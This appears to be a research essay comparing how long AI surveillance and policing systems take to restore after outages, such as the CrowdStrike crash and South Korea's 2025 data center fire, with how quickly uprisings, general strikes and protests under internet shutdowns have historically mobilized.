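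### Faults that someone has to repair by hand

Engineers can roll back a model remotely unless the fault prevents the machine from receiving a correction over the network.

On July 19, 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protective software on Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a repair. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, and if the disk was encrypted they first had to find its recovery key. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of the Windows computers running the software were back online. Delta Air Lines canceled flights for five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system had a backlog to clear.

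Some surveillance cameras analyze images with a chip inside the housing, and police carry phones and glasses that do similar work. If a bad update disabled these devices rather than the servers behind them, technicians would have to visit them one at a time. Shanghai's Pudong district has 290,000 cameras. If all of them failed and 500 technicians each repaired 20 a day, the work would take 29 days. But they could repair 10,000 on the first day, which might be enough to cover the main squares, stations and government buildings. In that case, the outage would last only a day for protesters who planned to meet in one of those squares.

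### The loss of a data center

The best-documented loss of government systems is South Korea's. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs the central government's computers. Firefighters needed 10 hours to contain the fire and nearly 22 to put it out, according to The Korea Times (2025). All of the site's systems went offline together, including the emergency call system. Officials first counted 647 systems, then raised the count to 709.

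The fire destroyed only 96 systems. Staff had shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Engineers restarted the equipment fairly quickly, and by 7 a.m. on Sunday they had more than half of the network equipment and 763 of 767 core security devices running again (The Asia Business Daily, *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*). Restoring the services was much slower, and by Monday afternoon 73 of the 647 were working.

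MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025) reports that the government gave priority to services that affect public safety, property and the economy. As a result, the most essential services came back sooner. On that same Monday, 20 of the 36 most essential services were running, compared with barely a tenth of all services. By October 13, engineers had restored 77.5 percent of the top grade of systems and 29.4 percent of the bottom grade, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%*.

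Giving systems priority could speed up their restoration only to a limited extent. By then the top grade had grown to 40 systems, of which 31 were back. Four days later the number was still 31, although the total number of restored systems had risen by 73, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. Engineers finished restoring the top grade on October 31, five weeks after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Recovery Rate Nears 90%... All First-Grade Systems Fully Restored*. The last two top-grade systems to return were a public service for real-time safety information and part of the system that officials use to manage disasters, which the government presumably did not want to leave until last. The final three systems across all grades returned on December 29, and the government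 announced full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire.

Officials greatly underestimated how long restoration would take. On the Sunday after the fire, they expected to need at least two weeks to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems. By Monday they were allowing up to a month for these and expected the remaining services back within one or two weeks. After more than two weeks, they had restored only 40 percent of the total. A government dealing with unrest would have the same difficulty judging how long its systems would be down. Protesters would know even less, and they would have to decide whether to come out without knowing whether the police systems would be down for hours or weeks.

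South Korea could have avoided most of this with a live mirror of the Daejeon site, a second set of servers that holds the same data and can take over at once. A failure of the government's administrative network in November 2023 had already prompted calls for one. Lee reports that a backup center in Gongju had been finished since May 2023 but had never opened because of budget delays. A regime whose police systems had a working mirror might get them back within minutes of a fire like this.

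Some of the data was never recovered. G-Drive, where civil servants stored their work files, had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. A fire or explosion at a police data center could likewise destroy stored video, which normally survives a service failure or a rollback. Based on the numbers in the earlier example, losing the stored video would encourage protest far more than losing the live system. But protesters could not count on the video being gone, because they could not know whether a copy existed elsewhere.

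War has caused even longer outages. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck several data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones, which was more than Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

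On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was replacing the equipment and promised an update on its services "in the coming months".

Most of Amazon's customers did not wait for the repairs. They set up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Their restoration time was the time it took to move, which Amazon has not disclosed. A regime that lost a data center would also try to move, but without a worldwide network like Amazon's, it would need enough spare AI chips at home or in a friendly country. Those are in short supply, and Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce such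 capacity is. A government could take chips from its universities and companies, but it would still have to install the police software and load the data.

### How a regime's repairs would differ

These records all come from commercial or civil systems, and almost none of the operators faced a hostile crowd. Whether a regime would restore its systems faster or slower than these operators depends partly on what caused the outage.

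A regime would get its police systems back faster than South Korea restored its government services, because it would restore its coercive functions first. South Korea had to think about post offices, procurement and bookings for crematoriums. A government that feared for its survival could leave all of those down and put every engineer on face matching in the capital. Priority seems to affect repair times at Microsoft too, where Chen and colleagues found that low-severity AI incidents stayed open longest because nobody hurried to fix them. The 95 days in South Korea are therefore a poor estimate of how long a regime's police would be without their AI systems. The three days it took to restore just over half of the essential services are a better estimate, and even that may be too long for a regime with a tested backup.

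Other conditions would slow the repair. Security agencies let few people see their systems, so fewer engineers could help. Microsoft's staff fixed incidents faster when they had a written guide to the problem, but no guide would exist for a new kind of failure. Officials might hide the fault from their superiors for the first few hours. A saboteur who still had access could cause another outage. That second failure would undo the repair, as one did during DeepSeek's overnight outage.

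Unrest could also add to the load on a police system. Timeouts and machines that ran out of resources caused about 70 percent of the failures that Ranganathan and colleagues traced to the program running the model. A system that copes on a normal day might stall when cameras across the city showed crowds and many commanders sent queries at once. After engineers restored it, it could keep failing until they added capacity or turned some users away.

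Unrest would mainly delay repairs that require someone to travel. An engineer with a secure connection can roll back a model from another city while crowds fill the capital. Replacing a burned server or resetting thousands of cameras means sending people and parts through streets that protesters may have blocked, and the technicians might join a strike or refuse to go. Unrest would therefore add the most time to repairs that already take days or weeks in peacetime, while failures that normally last a few hours would probably stay short.

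### Restoration times by cause

In the table below, partial service means that a useful part of the system worked again. The times run from the start of the failure and are not averages. The news tends to cover the longest outages, so a typical one is probably shorter than most of those listed.

| Cause | Case | Time to partial service | Time to full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failure | ChatGPT, September 2026 (first error only) | — | 34 minutes |
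| Service failure | Grok, September 2026 | — | about 3.5 hours |
| Service failure | DeepSeek, October 2026 | — | about 5 hours |
| Service failure | DeepSeek, March 2026 | about 2 hours, then failed again | about 13 hours |
| Bad model behavior, clean version available | OpenAI, April 2025 | about 2.5 days | about 4 days |
| Bad model behavior, cause hard to find | Anthropic, August–September 2025 | most answers unaffected throughout | about 6 weeks |
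| Flaw in every version of a model | no known case | unknown | unknown |
| Repair by hand | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | hours for the first machines | 6 days for about 97 percent |
| Loss of a data center | South Korea, September 2025 | 3 days for just over half of essential services, 5 weeks for all | 95 days |
| Loss of several data centers | Amazon in the Gulf, March 2026 | most customers moved elsewhere | not restored after 6 months |

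## How fast uprisings and general strikes have formed

A crowd can fill a square in an evening, but it often takes months to bring down a government. Mobilization time ends between these two points, at a decisive moment that people usually recognize only afterward. Historians can often date that moment to the day, and sometimes to the minute, in well-documented uprisings and strikes.

Each of the three uprisings and four general strikes described here had a public trigger, such as a televised speech or troops marching into a capital, so people could assume that others had heard about it too. None began with the failure of a surveillance system. If a government tried to hide an outage, people would also need time to notice it, which would add to every figure below.

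### Leipzig: two weeks

Leipzig's Monday demonstrations of 1989, which Lohmann modeled as a cascade, grew over weeks. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the population through a dense network of informers. Two protests earlier that year did not grow. In January, about 500 people demonstrated in the city for reform and police arrested 53 of them, according to a chronology on the city's tourism site, leipzig.travel. In May, about 1,000 people protested against rigged local elections.

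On September 11, 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans who wanted to leave for the West, and those who stayed could see from the scale of the exodus how many others were unhappy. In Leipzig, St. Nicholas Church held peace prayers every Monday, so the opposition already had a time and place to gather. Police arrested 120 people outside the church on the day the border opened. Two weeks later, on September 25, about 5,000 people marched on the ring road around the city center for the first time, and the surprised police let them, according to *September 25, 1989*, an account by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the former Stasi building.

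The crowd then grew faster than the force the police were willing to use. On October 2, up to 20,000 people broke through a police line before officers with shields, batons and dogs attacked them, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. A week later, on October 9, about 70,000 marchers faced 8,000 police and other security personnel. The police chief suggested a retreat. The acting head of the ruling party in Leipzig could not reach Erich Honecker, the national leader, by telephone, and on his own authority canceled the order to act. The forces withdrew at 6:35 p.m., according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*.

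So the march that the police could not contain came 14 days after the first large one. The crowd doubled about every 3.7 days, or 88 hours, which is one-seventh as fast as the slower rate in the earlier illustration. At Leipzig's pace, 1,000 protesters would need about 24 days to become 100,000. The average is a little artificial because the big marches happened only on Mondays.

The police had beaten back 20,000 people but gave way to 70,000, so the largest crowd they could handle was somewhere between the two, at least when their commanders had no new orders from Berlin. The limit might have been higher if Honecker had answered the telephone.

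The government lasted another month. West German television spread the news of the march, as *9 October in Leipzig* recounts. 

Honecker fell nine days later. Turnout peaked on November 6. Leipzig.travel puts it at 400,000, and *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) puts it at more than 300,000. The government resigned the next day, and the Berlin Wall opened two days after that. Surveillance was of little use to the regime in those last weeks because everyone already knew the police had backed down.

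Although two weeks is quick, the organization behind the East German protests took years to build. Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025), in *Networks of Dissent*, traced the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors to find personal ties between East German cities. Such a tie raised the chance that protest would spread to a city in a given week by up to 4.9 percentage points. Because protests were rare, this was a relative increase of more than 60 percent.

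To rule out that politically minded pastors had simply chosen to live in rebellious places, the economists looked only at ties from pastors' first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They also checked pastors who had worked in the same place a few years apart and found no similar effect, according to Berlin School of Economics' *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?*. The ties mattered even where the Stasi had many informers. The economists estimate that without the ties, East Germany would have had about 380 protests in ten weeks instead of 566, as Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) reports. An outage would presumably help people with ties like these much more than strangers, who would first have to find one another.

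### Kathmandu: five days

Nepal's uprising of September 2025 took five days from its trigger to the prime minister's resignation, and its organizers spent most of that time preparing. On September 4, the elected government of K.P. Sharma Oli banned 26 social media platforms and messaging apps. Many young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and the luxurious lives of the political elite. Over the next three days, opponents of the ban gathered on Discord, a banned chat platform they could still reach with software that disguises a user's location. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025), which reconstructs the uprising from 52 interviews and 50 verified videos, reports that their groups soon had tens of thousands of members.

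The protest itself escalated within hours. People began to gather at about 9 a.m. on September 8, with official permission, and set off for parliament at 11. Half an hour later they pulled down the only barricade on their route. The authorities declared a curfew at about 12:30 p.m., and police opened fire five minutes later. They killed 17 people in Kathmandu that afternoon. In the evening, the home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban.

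Those concessions did not stop the protests. The next day, crowds overran all but a few of the capital's police stations and occupied parliament. Oli resigned that afternoon, about 30 hours after the first protesters had gathered. Human Rights Watch found that security forces were largely absent while arson spread across the city. The army, Nepal's strongest fallback force, did not deploy until about 10 p.m. Its headquarters then became the center of talks on a new government, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Inside the five days when Army headquarters became Nepal’s political centre* (2026), and an interim prime minister took over on September 12.

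The shootings probably sped up mobilization. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that protest there in 2024 also rose sharply after the first widely publicized death of a protester. A fallback force that panics and shoots protesters when its usual tools fail could therefore speed up mobilization rather than slow it.

Kathmandu's police also made a mistake that an outage of AI surveillance might cause. An officer who knew the operation told Human Rights Watch that the police had underestimated the turnout. They left other roads to parliament open, and an organizer at the barricade could see that there were too few officers. Software that tracked the growth of the Discord groups might have warned the police over the weekend. If so, an outage while protesters are preparing could help them more than one on the day of the march,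 even if every system was working again before they set off.

Although the uprising succeeded, police had by November 10 arrested 423 people over the violence of September 9. The group that broke into a housing complex to attack a minister's home disabled the complex's security cameras, evidently to avoid being identified.

### Seoul: two and a half hours

The fastest of the seven cases was in South Korea, a democracy with a sitting parliament. At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast an appeal from his car for people to come to the National Assembly. Within about an hour and a half, a few thousand people had gathered at its gates, and soldiers were landing by helicopter. Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and at about 1 a.m.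 the 190 lawmakers inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave, and Yoon accepted the vote at about 4:30 a.m.

South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it, but removing him took four months. The first impeachment vote failed on December 7, 2024, because too few members took part. The Assembly impeached him a week later, suspending him from office, as at least 200,000 people gathered outside. The Constitutional Court removed him on April 4, 2025.

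The crowd on the first night was small for a city of more than nine million people, but it only had to help delay the army until the lawmakers could vote, and many of the soldiers were reluctant. The vote then gave officers a legal reason to stop. Opponents of a dictatorship have no such vote to protect, so they would have to hold the streets for much longer, against forces that no lawful authority was telling to go home.

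Seoul shows how quickly people can gather when everyone hears the same news at once and knows where to go. South Koreans were also used to protesting and had little reason to think the police had spent years building files on them. Under a regime with heavy surveillance, lingering fear of being identified and punished would slow people down even during an outage.

### What strikers need

A general strike can put as much pressure on a government as a street protest, even if everyone stays at home. Facial recognition cannot pick out people who stay at home, and soldiers have no crowd to shoot at. If transport workers strike first, other workers can blame their absence on the lack of buses. Lower risk should mean lower participation thresholds, so a strike might begin among people who would never march.

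However, employers know who was absent. Attendance lists and payroll records are ordinary databases that would survive the failure of an AI system, and a government could use them to identify strikers weeks later. An outage of street surveillance therefore adds less protection for strikers than for marchers. An outage of censorship and message monitoring would help strikers more, since they have to agree on a date across many workplaces.

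Strikers' main protection is their numbers and how hard they are to replace. A government can dismiss a few hundred clerks, but if it dismissed everyone who runs the power stations, the electricity would soon go off.

A long protest is also harder on strikers than on marchers. Leipzig's marches began in the early evening, so most people could take part without losing a day's pay. A striker loses wages from the first day and, after a week or two, may have trouble feeding a family. Union strike funds and credit from shopkeepers can help, but without such support a strike may collapse before it has done enough damage to change anything. A strike is also harder to see than a crowd. Someone at home can tell that the trams have stopped but not whether the factory across town is working, and if the news is censored, may have only rumors to go on.

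### Four general strikes

Germany's strike against the Kapp Putsch was the quickest success. Early on Saturday, March 13, 1920, a naval brigade marched into Berlin to make Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of government. The elected ministers fled. A call for a general strike went out that day in the name of the Social Democratic ministers, and the unions, which had millions of members, took it up. By Monday, Berlin had no trams and little gas, water or electricity. Estimates of the number of strikers nationwide run as high as 12 million.

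Kapp gave up on March 17, four days after he arrived. Besides the strike, he faced senior civil servants who refused to follow his orders and a central bank that refused to give him money. The legal government supported the strikers, and they were resisting a man who had been in office for two days. A regime with years of practice and a loyal bureaucracy would be much harder for a strike to paralyze.

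In 1944, strikers in El Salvador took about two weeks to bring down a president who had ruled for more than twelve years. Army officers rebelled against Maximiliano Hernández Martínez on April 2, and loyal troops defeated them within two days. The executions that followed caused widespread anger. University students began to strike in late April and urged others to stay at home. Shops, banks and offices closed in the first days of May, and doctors and railway workers joined the strike. On May 7, police shot and killed a young man from a wealthy family. Martínez announced his resignation the next day and left office on May 9.

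The country had no strong national union, so student committees and professional associations did most of the organizing. They collected money for workers who could not afford to lose their wages, and many employers closed their businesses. Staying at home suited people who remembered 1932, when Martínez's troops had massacred thousands of peasants after a revolt. The strike removed President Martínez but left the army's power intact. In October, another officer seized the presidency, and military rule lasted until 1979.

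Uruguay's general strike formed faster than El Salvador's but failed. On June 27, 1973, President Juan María Bordaberry closed parliament with the army's backing. Within hours, workers were occupying factories across the country, because the national union federation had decided years earlier to answer a coup with a general strike.

However, the military held together. The government outlawed the federation within a week and then allowed employers to dismiss anyone who did not return to work. Soldiers cleared occupied plants, and workers went back into some of them after the soldiers left. Because the strikers occupied their workplaces instead of staying at home, the army knew where to find them. The federation called off the strike on July 11, after two weeks, and the dictatorship lasted until 1985.

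Iran's oil workers took much longer to shut down production, and they won. On September 8, 1978, troops killed demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square, and workers at the city's refinery struck the next day. The strikes reached the southern oil fields in October. In November, a new military government forced many workers back with arrests and threats, and output partly recovered. The workers walked out again in December. By the end of that month, production had fallen from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than Iran itself used, and exports had stopped. The Shah left on January 16, 1979, and his last government fell on February 11.

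Independent unions were illegal in Iran, so the workers formed their own strike committees, and bazaar merchants helped pay the strikers. The strikes deprived the government of its main income, but huge marches took place at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the strikes alone achieved.

The table measures each case from its first large crowd or stoppage. Which moment was decisive is a matter of judgment, especially in Iran, where the halt to oil exports is only one candidate.

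| Case | From trigger to first large crowd or stoppage | From there to decisive moment | From there to change of government | Existing organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 1989 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Churches, weekly prayers |
| Nepal, 2025 | 4 days | about 1 day | about 30 hours | Online groups, mostly days old |
| Seoul, 2024 | about 1 hour | about 1.5 hours | 4 months | Parliament, parties, free press |
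| Germany, 1920 | same day | 4 days | Elected government returned within days | Mass unions, legal government |
| El Salvador, 1944 | about 3 weeks | about 2 weeks | about 2 weeks | Students, professional associations |
| Uruguay, 1973 | hours | none; strike ended after 2 weeks | none until 1985 | National union federation with a plan |
| Iran, 1978–79 | 1 day | about 15 weeks | 18 weeks to the Shah's departure, 22 to the fall of his government | Strike committees, mosques, bazaars |

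### Strikers who keep the systems down

Iran's striking power workers cut Tehran's electricity in the evening, when state television was broadcasting the news, and so took away one of the government's means of control. In an outage of AI surveillance and policing, engineers, electricians and data center staff could do something similar by staying home, so the time needed to restore the systems would depend partly on the protest itself.

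For work that many people can share, the effect is easy to calculate. If a share s of the repair workers stays away, then

restoration time = normal restoration time ÷ (1 − s).

In the earlier example, 500 technicians needed 29 days to visit 290,000 disabled cameras. If 60 percent of them went on strike, the remaining 200 would need about 73 days. They would need two and a half days instead of one to visit the 10,000 most important cameras. That extra day and a half could matter more to protesters than the six-week delay in visiting all the cameras, because it falls when the police most need to see the main squares.

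The formula does not work for specialized repairs. If six engineers understand a system, the police may manage with three of them, but the repair may stop if all six refuse. A remote rollback may need only one loyal engineer.

Strikers would also have to act before engineers finished the repair. Germany's strike took two days to reach full strength, long enough for engineers to fix most of the service failures described earlier. Uruguay's workers went on strike within hours, but only because they had a plan.

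A government can respond by paying engineers more, bringing in military technicians or putting guards in the control room. Iran's experience in November 1978 suggests that threats work for a while, but they work less well on people who pretend to cooperate. An engineer can test every change three times and honestly report that the fault is hard to fix, and a police chief who does not understand the system cannot easily tell caution from sabotage.

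Automation changes which workers a regime depends on. Kapp failed partly because officials would not do his paperwork. A government that used AI agents for this work would have less to fear from striking clerks while the agents were running. During an outage, however, it would need clerks again and might have too few.

### How long campaigns usually last

Most campaigns against governments take far longer than those in the table. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average and the violent ones about nine. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent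 ones.

An outage would not have to cover a whole campaign, which lasts three years on average, more than ten times as long as South Korea took to restore its systems after the data center fire. Those three years include quiet months, negotiations and failed attempts, and a few very long campaigns raise the average. A movement could make little progress for most of that time and then become impossible to contain in a weekend. The average mainly shows that the first large protest seldom decides the outcome.

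Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. In Chenoweth's later data, fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 did. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have drawn smaller shares of the population and relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other methods. Governments have also learned to use digital tools against organizers. In Belarus in 2020, very large crowds protested for weeks, but the president stayed in power.

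Chenoweth's "3.5 percent rule" is the observation that hardly any campaign failed once that share of the population had taken part in its largest event. The rule describes how large successful movements eventually became, but local police may lose control much earlier, when one city's crowd is too large for the officers there. In East Germany, with about 16 million people, 3.5 percent would have meant some 570,000 protesters, but the police in Leipzig gave way to 70,000, or about 0.4 percent of the population. In Seoul, a few thousand people were enough to help the lawmakers. The relevant crowd size for mobilization time is therefore the smaller one, at which local police lose control, provided that reinforcements do not arrive.

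### The attempts that police stopped

All these cases share a selection problem, because people remember uprisings that succeeded quickly and forget attempts that police stopped on the first afternoon. For example, a study of fast uprisings would include Nepal's in September 2025 but omit the unrest in Kathmandu on March 28 of that year. Thousands of supporters of the former king demonstrated that day in the same part of the city where the September marchers later headed for parliament. They burned houses and vehicles and attacked the offices of two media companies. Two people died, police arrested more than 100, and a curfew ended the unrest.

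General strikes have a similar record. Workers in Berlin struck in March 1919, a year before the Kapp Putsch, and government forces killed at least 1,200 people in the fighting that grew out of the strike. Spain's unions began a general strike on August 13, 1917, that lasted roughly as long as the Kapp Putsch. The army had suppressed it by August 18, after 71 deaths and about 2,000 arrests.

A large, fast crowd can also fail. In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt that began with a strike by building workers in Berlin and spread across the country the next day. Soviet tanks crushed it. Lohmann notes that mass demonstrations were unheard of in East Germany from then until 1989. The 1953 crowd was about seven times the size of Leipzig's on October 9, 1989, and formed in about a tenth of the time, but it faced troops who had orders to shoot and obeyed them.

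Studying only the uprisings that succeeded can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose opponents of various regimes try to start 200 uprisings, and police stop 190 of them on the first day. Within a week, eight of the other ten pass the point where police can contain them, and the last two take longer. A historian who studied only those ten would correctly report that 80 percent of them passed that point within a week. But someone deciding whether to join a new attempt needs the share of all 200 attempts that did so, which is 4 percent.

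AI surveillance probably increases the number of attempted protests that go unrecorded. If police identify an organizer from her messages and visit her at home, no crowd forms for newspapers to report. An outage might let some of these attempts go ahead, but nobody knows how many there are or how quickly they would grow.

Hindsight also affects the cases that did leave a record. Lohmann points out that the best-known survey of Leipzig's protesters took place in late 1990, when everyone knew they had won, and she doubts they would have given the same answers after a defeat. Hindsight affects which moments look decisive, too. The marchers on October 9 could see the police withdraw at 6:35 p.m. but could not know whether a larger force would be waiting the following Monday.

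## What happens to protest when governments cut the internet

Governments often shut down networks during unrest, so there are many records of people trying to mobilize with their phones cut off. Governments ordered 271 shutdowns in 2025, according to *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (Schmidheiser and Radenkovic, 2026).

### What a shutdown can stand in for

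An internet shutdown is in some ways the opposite of an AI coercion outage, in which the police lose their software while protesters can still use their phones. In a shutdown, protesters lose internet access, but the police keep their radios, their guns and usually their cameras. In Delhi in 2026, the authorities cut mobile internet across much of the city center during student protests and combined this with automated biometric surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP protests meet internet shutdowns and pervasive surveillance*.

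A government that cuts the internet does lose some of its own monitoring, since it cannot read messages that nobody can send. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found signs of this in Syria's civil war. The government killed more indiscriminately where internet access was limited, and more often targeted individuals where access was good. She attributes this to the government losing information about whom to target when it restricts access. An AI outage might have a similar effect if police who could no longer pick out the organizers fired on the whole crowd.

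Everyone with a phone notices an internet shutdown within minutes and can assume that everyone else has too, but a government might hide a failure of its face matching for days. Shutdowns therefore provide useful evidence about how long people take to mobilize without networks, but little about how long they would take to notice a surveillance outage.

### Egypt, January 28, 2011

The best-known shutdown to backfire came three days into the protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Just after midnight on January 28, the government shut down every major internet provider except one that served the stock exchange. That morning it cut mobile phone service in most areas. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo 2013) estimates that 20,000 to 50,000 people had gone to Tahrir Square in Cairo on January 25. On January 28, more than 200,000 filled the city center. By 6 p.m. the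 crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral, according to *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour 2017). The blackout lasted five days, and Mubarak left office on February 11.

The police therefore lost control about 18 hours after the internet went off, and only about six hours after the midday prayers where many of the marches began.

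Hassanpour's *Mobilization from the Margins* (2017) argues that the shutdown helped the protesters. In its network model, a radical minority lives among a cautious majority, and people are influenced by what their own contacts do. A group of radicals can keep protesting if each member has more contacts inside the group than outside it. Suppose four radicals on one street all know one another, and each also knows two cautious neighbors. Each radical has three contacts who are protesting and two who are staying home, so all four keep protesting. If phones then connect each of them to four more cautious people, only three of each radical's nine contacts are protesting, and all four stop. Cutting off the phones would lead them to start protesting again.

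Hassanpour calls the smallest group that can sustain itself in this way a minimal core. In one of his examples, people on a grid are connected only to those nearby, and extending everyone's reach by one step raises the minimal core to 121 people. Small groups of radicals therefore survive more easily when communication is poor.

The model does not imply that a shutdown always increases protest. In Hassanpour's laboratory experiments, 720 subjects played a game in which taking a risk was rewarded only if a majority also took it. When he placed the boldest players at the edge of the network, both near-total participation and near-total apathy became more common. *Spontaneous Collective Action* analyzes daily protest data from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and also links changes in protest to people on the edges of social networks.

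The evidence from Cairo is about where people protested. In Hassanpour's survey of 740 residents, the share of protesters who went to Tahrir Square was smallest on January 28. Maps of the main incidents in the 18-day uprising also show that they were most widely spread during the blackout. In a French monthly, Hassanpour (2012) described how this happened. People worried about relatives went into the streets to find out what was going on, some carried messages along the metro lines, and crowds gathered at local squares and mosques instead of trying to reach Tahrir. The police found many small revolts harder to suppress than one large gathering.

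For Damascus in 2012, where he had daily records of the fighting, Hassanpour measured the spread as

dispersion = sum of the distances between every pair of incidents ÷ number of incidents.

The dispersion of incidents, as Hassanpour measures it, peaked during a two-day blackout. But this measure also rises when there are more incidents. Four incidents that are 5 kilometers apart on average have a dispersion of 7.5 kilometers, while eight with the same average distance have a dispersion of 17.5 kilometers. The peak could therefore mean there was more fighting, not that it was more scattered, although Hassanpour reports the same result with other definitions of dispersion.

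The main objection to his account of Egypt is that the January 28 protest would have been very large anyway. It was a Friday, when millions of Egyptians gather at mosques, and Good Authority's *The power of prayer* gives this as the reason the shutdown did not stop the protests. Before the internet went off, activists had also posted a list of more than 30 mosques and churches where people could meet, according to Common Dreams (2011). With so many starting points and police blocking the routes to Tahrir, the crowds would probably have been scattered even if phones had worked.

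Hassanpour's second case has the same weakness, because the shutdown also fell on a Friday. Syria cut the internet on June 3, 2011, and the Associated Press reported what appeared to be the biggest protests of the ten-week uprising, in towns that had previously seen less unrest. Troops killed 34 people, and the government survived.

Gerbaudo's interviews give some direct evidence that the shutdown brought people out. Egyptian activists told him that it had turned passive young people against Mubarak and that sympathizers who could no longer follow events online went to see for themselves. But he interviewed only 15 people, all middle-class activists, several months after they had won. His sample leaves out people who stayed home on January 28 because they could not reach their friends.

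### Comparisons across many shutdowns

India offers better evidence of a general pattern because its state governments have ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns there coincided with large increases in violent protest and much smaller increases in peaceful protest. He argues that people who cannot communicate turn to violence because a riot needs less coordination than a march. Peaceful protest did increase when the state used violence during a shutdown.

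These figures do not show that shutdowns cause riots, because officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble. Officials also choose places for political reasons. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that Indian shutdowns tend to target political opponents.

A preliminary paper, *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), uses stray phone signals to get around this problem. When an Indian district loses its internet, people near its border can sometimes still connect through powerful towers in the next district. Schiller compared 102 subdistricts that kept a signal this way with 128 neighboring ones that did not, counting riots in the week before and the week after each shutdown. Riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where the signal remained and by about 0.21 where it was lost. Unrest therefore faded more slowly than it would have with the internet on, although the second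 figure, seen alone, could make the shutdown look effective.

Schiller detected no effect of shutdowns on peaceful protests and found only limited support for Hassanpour's idea that shutdowns scatter them. Riots did spread to more subdistricts, but he thinks this was mostly because rioting increased overall. His study excludes Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns can last for months.

Another causal comparison suggests the opposite. On a World Bank blog, a researcher compares townships, apparently in Myanmar, with more and fewer internet users. When the shutdown began, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and recorded protests by about 25 percent. Part of the fall in protests may reflect missing reports, since news of a small protest is less likely to reach the people who compile the data when the internet is down.

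Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, used daily counts of demonstrations and riots to study African countries that shut down networks between January 2017 and early May 2019. They found that shutdowns had no strong or consistent effect on protest in either direction. But where protests had already been going on for some time, they usually continued or surged after the cut. In Ethiopia, demonstrations around the social media shutdown of December 2017 peaked on two days, one before the shutdown and one in the middle of it. In Algeria, protest reached some of its highest frequencies during shutdowns in both 2017 and 2019. Rydzak and colleagues chose cases where people were already protesting, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their findings therefore apply better to a movement already under way than to one that has yet to start.

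### Killing during shutdowns in Syria

A government can also use a shutdown to prepare an attack. Gohdes compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. State violence rose sharply just before and during the outages, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Gohdes writes in Good Authority that the rise was steepest where government and opposition forces were fighting each other directly.

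She also tested whether the government was cutting the internet to hide atrocities. If it were, a larger share of deaths should have gone unrecorded during outages, but she did not find this in her estimates. She concludes that the outages were part of military operations, meant to stop opposition groups from coordinating a defense.

Syria was at war for most of this period, so the figures do not apply directly to unarmed crowds. But they show that a larger crowd may be needed to overwhelm the security forces during a shutdown, because the forces may be preparing to use more violence than before.

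### Sudan, 2018–19

Sudan's opposition kept organizing during two long shutdowns within seven months. The first began soon after protests over rising prices spread from the northeastern city of Atbara in December 2018. President Omar al-Bashir's government ordered internet providers to block social media, and the block lasted 68 days. Some people got around it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, but Facebook's share of the country's social media page views still fell from about 56 percent to less than 10 percent.

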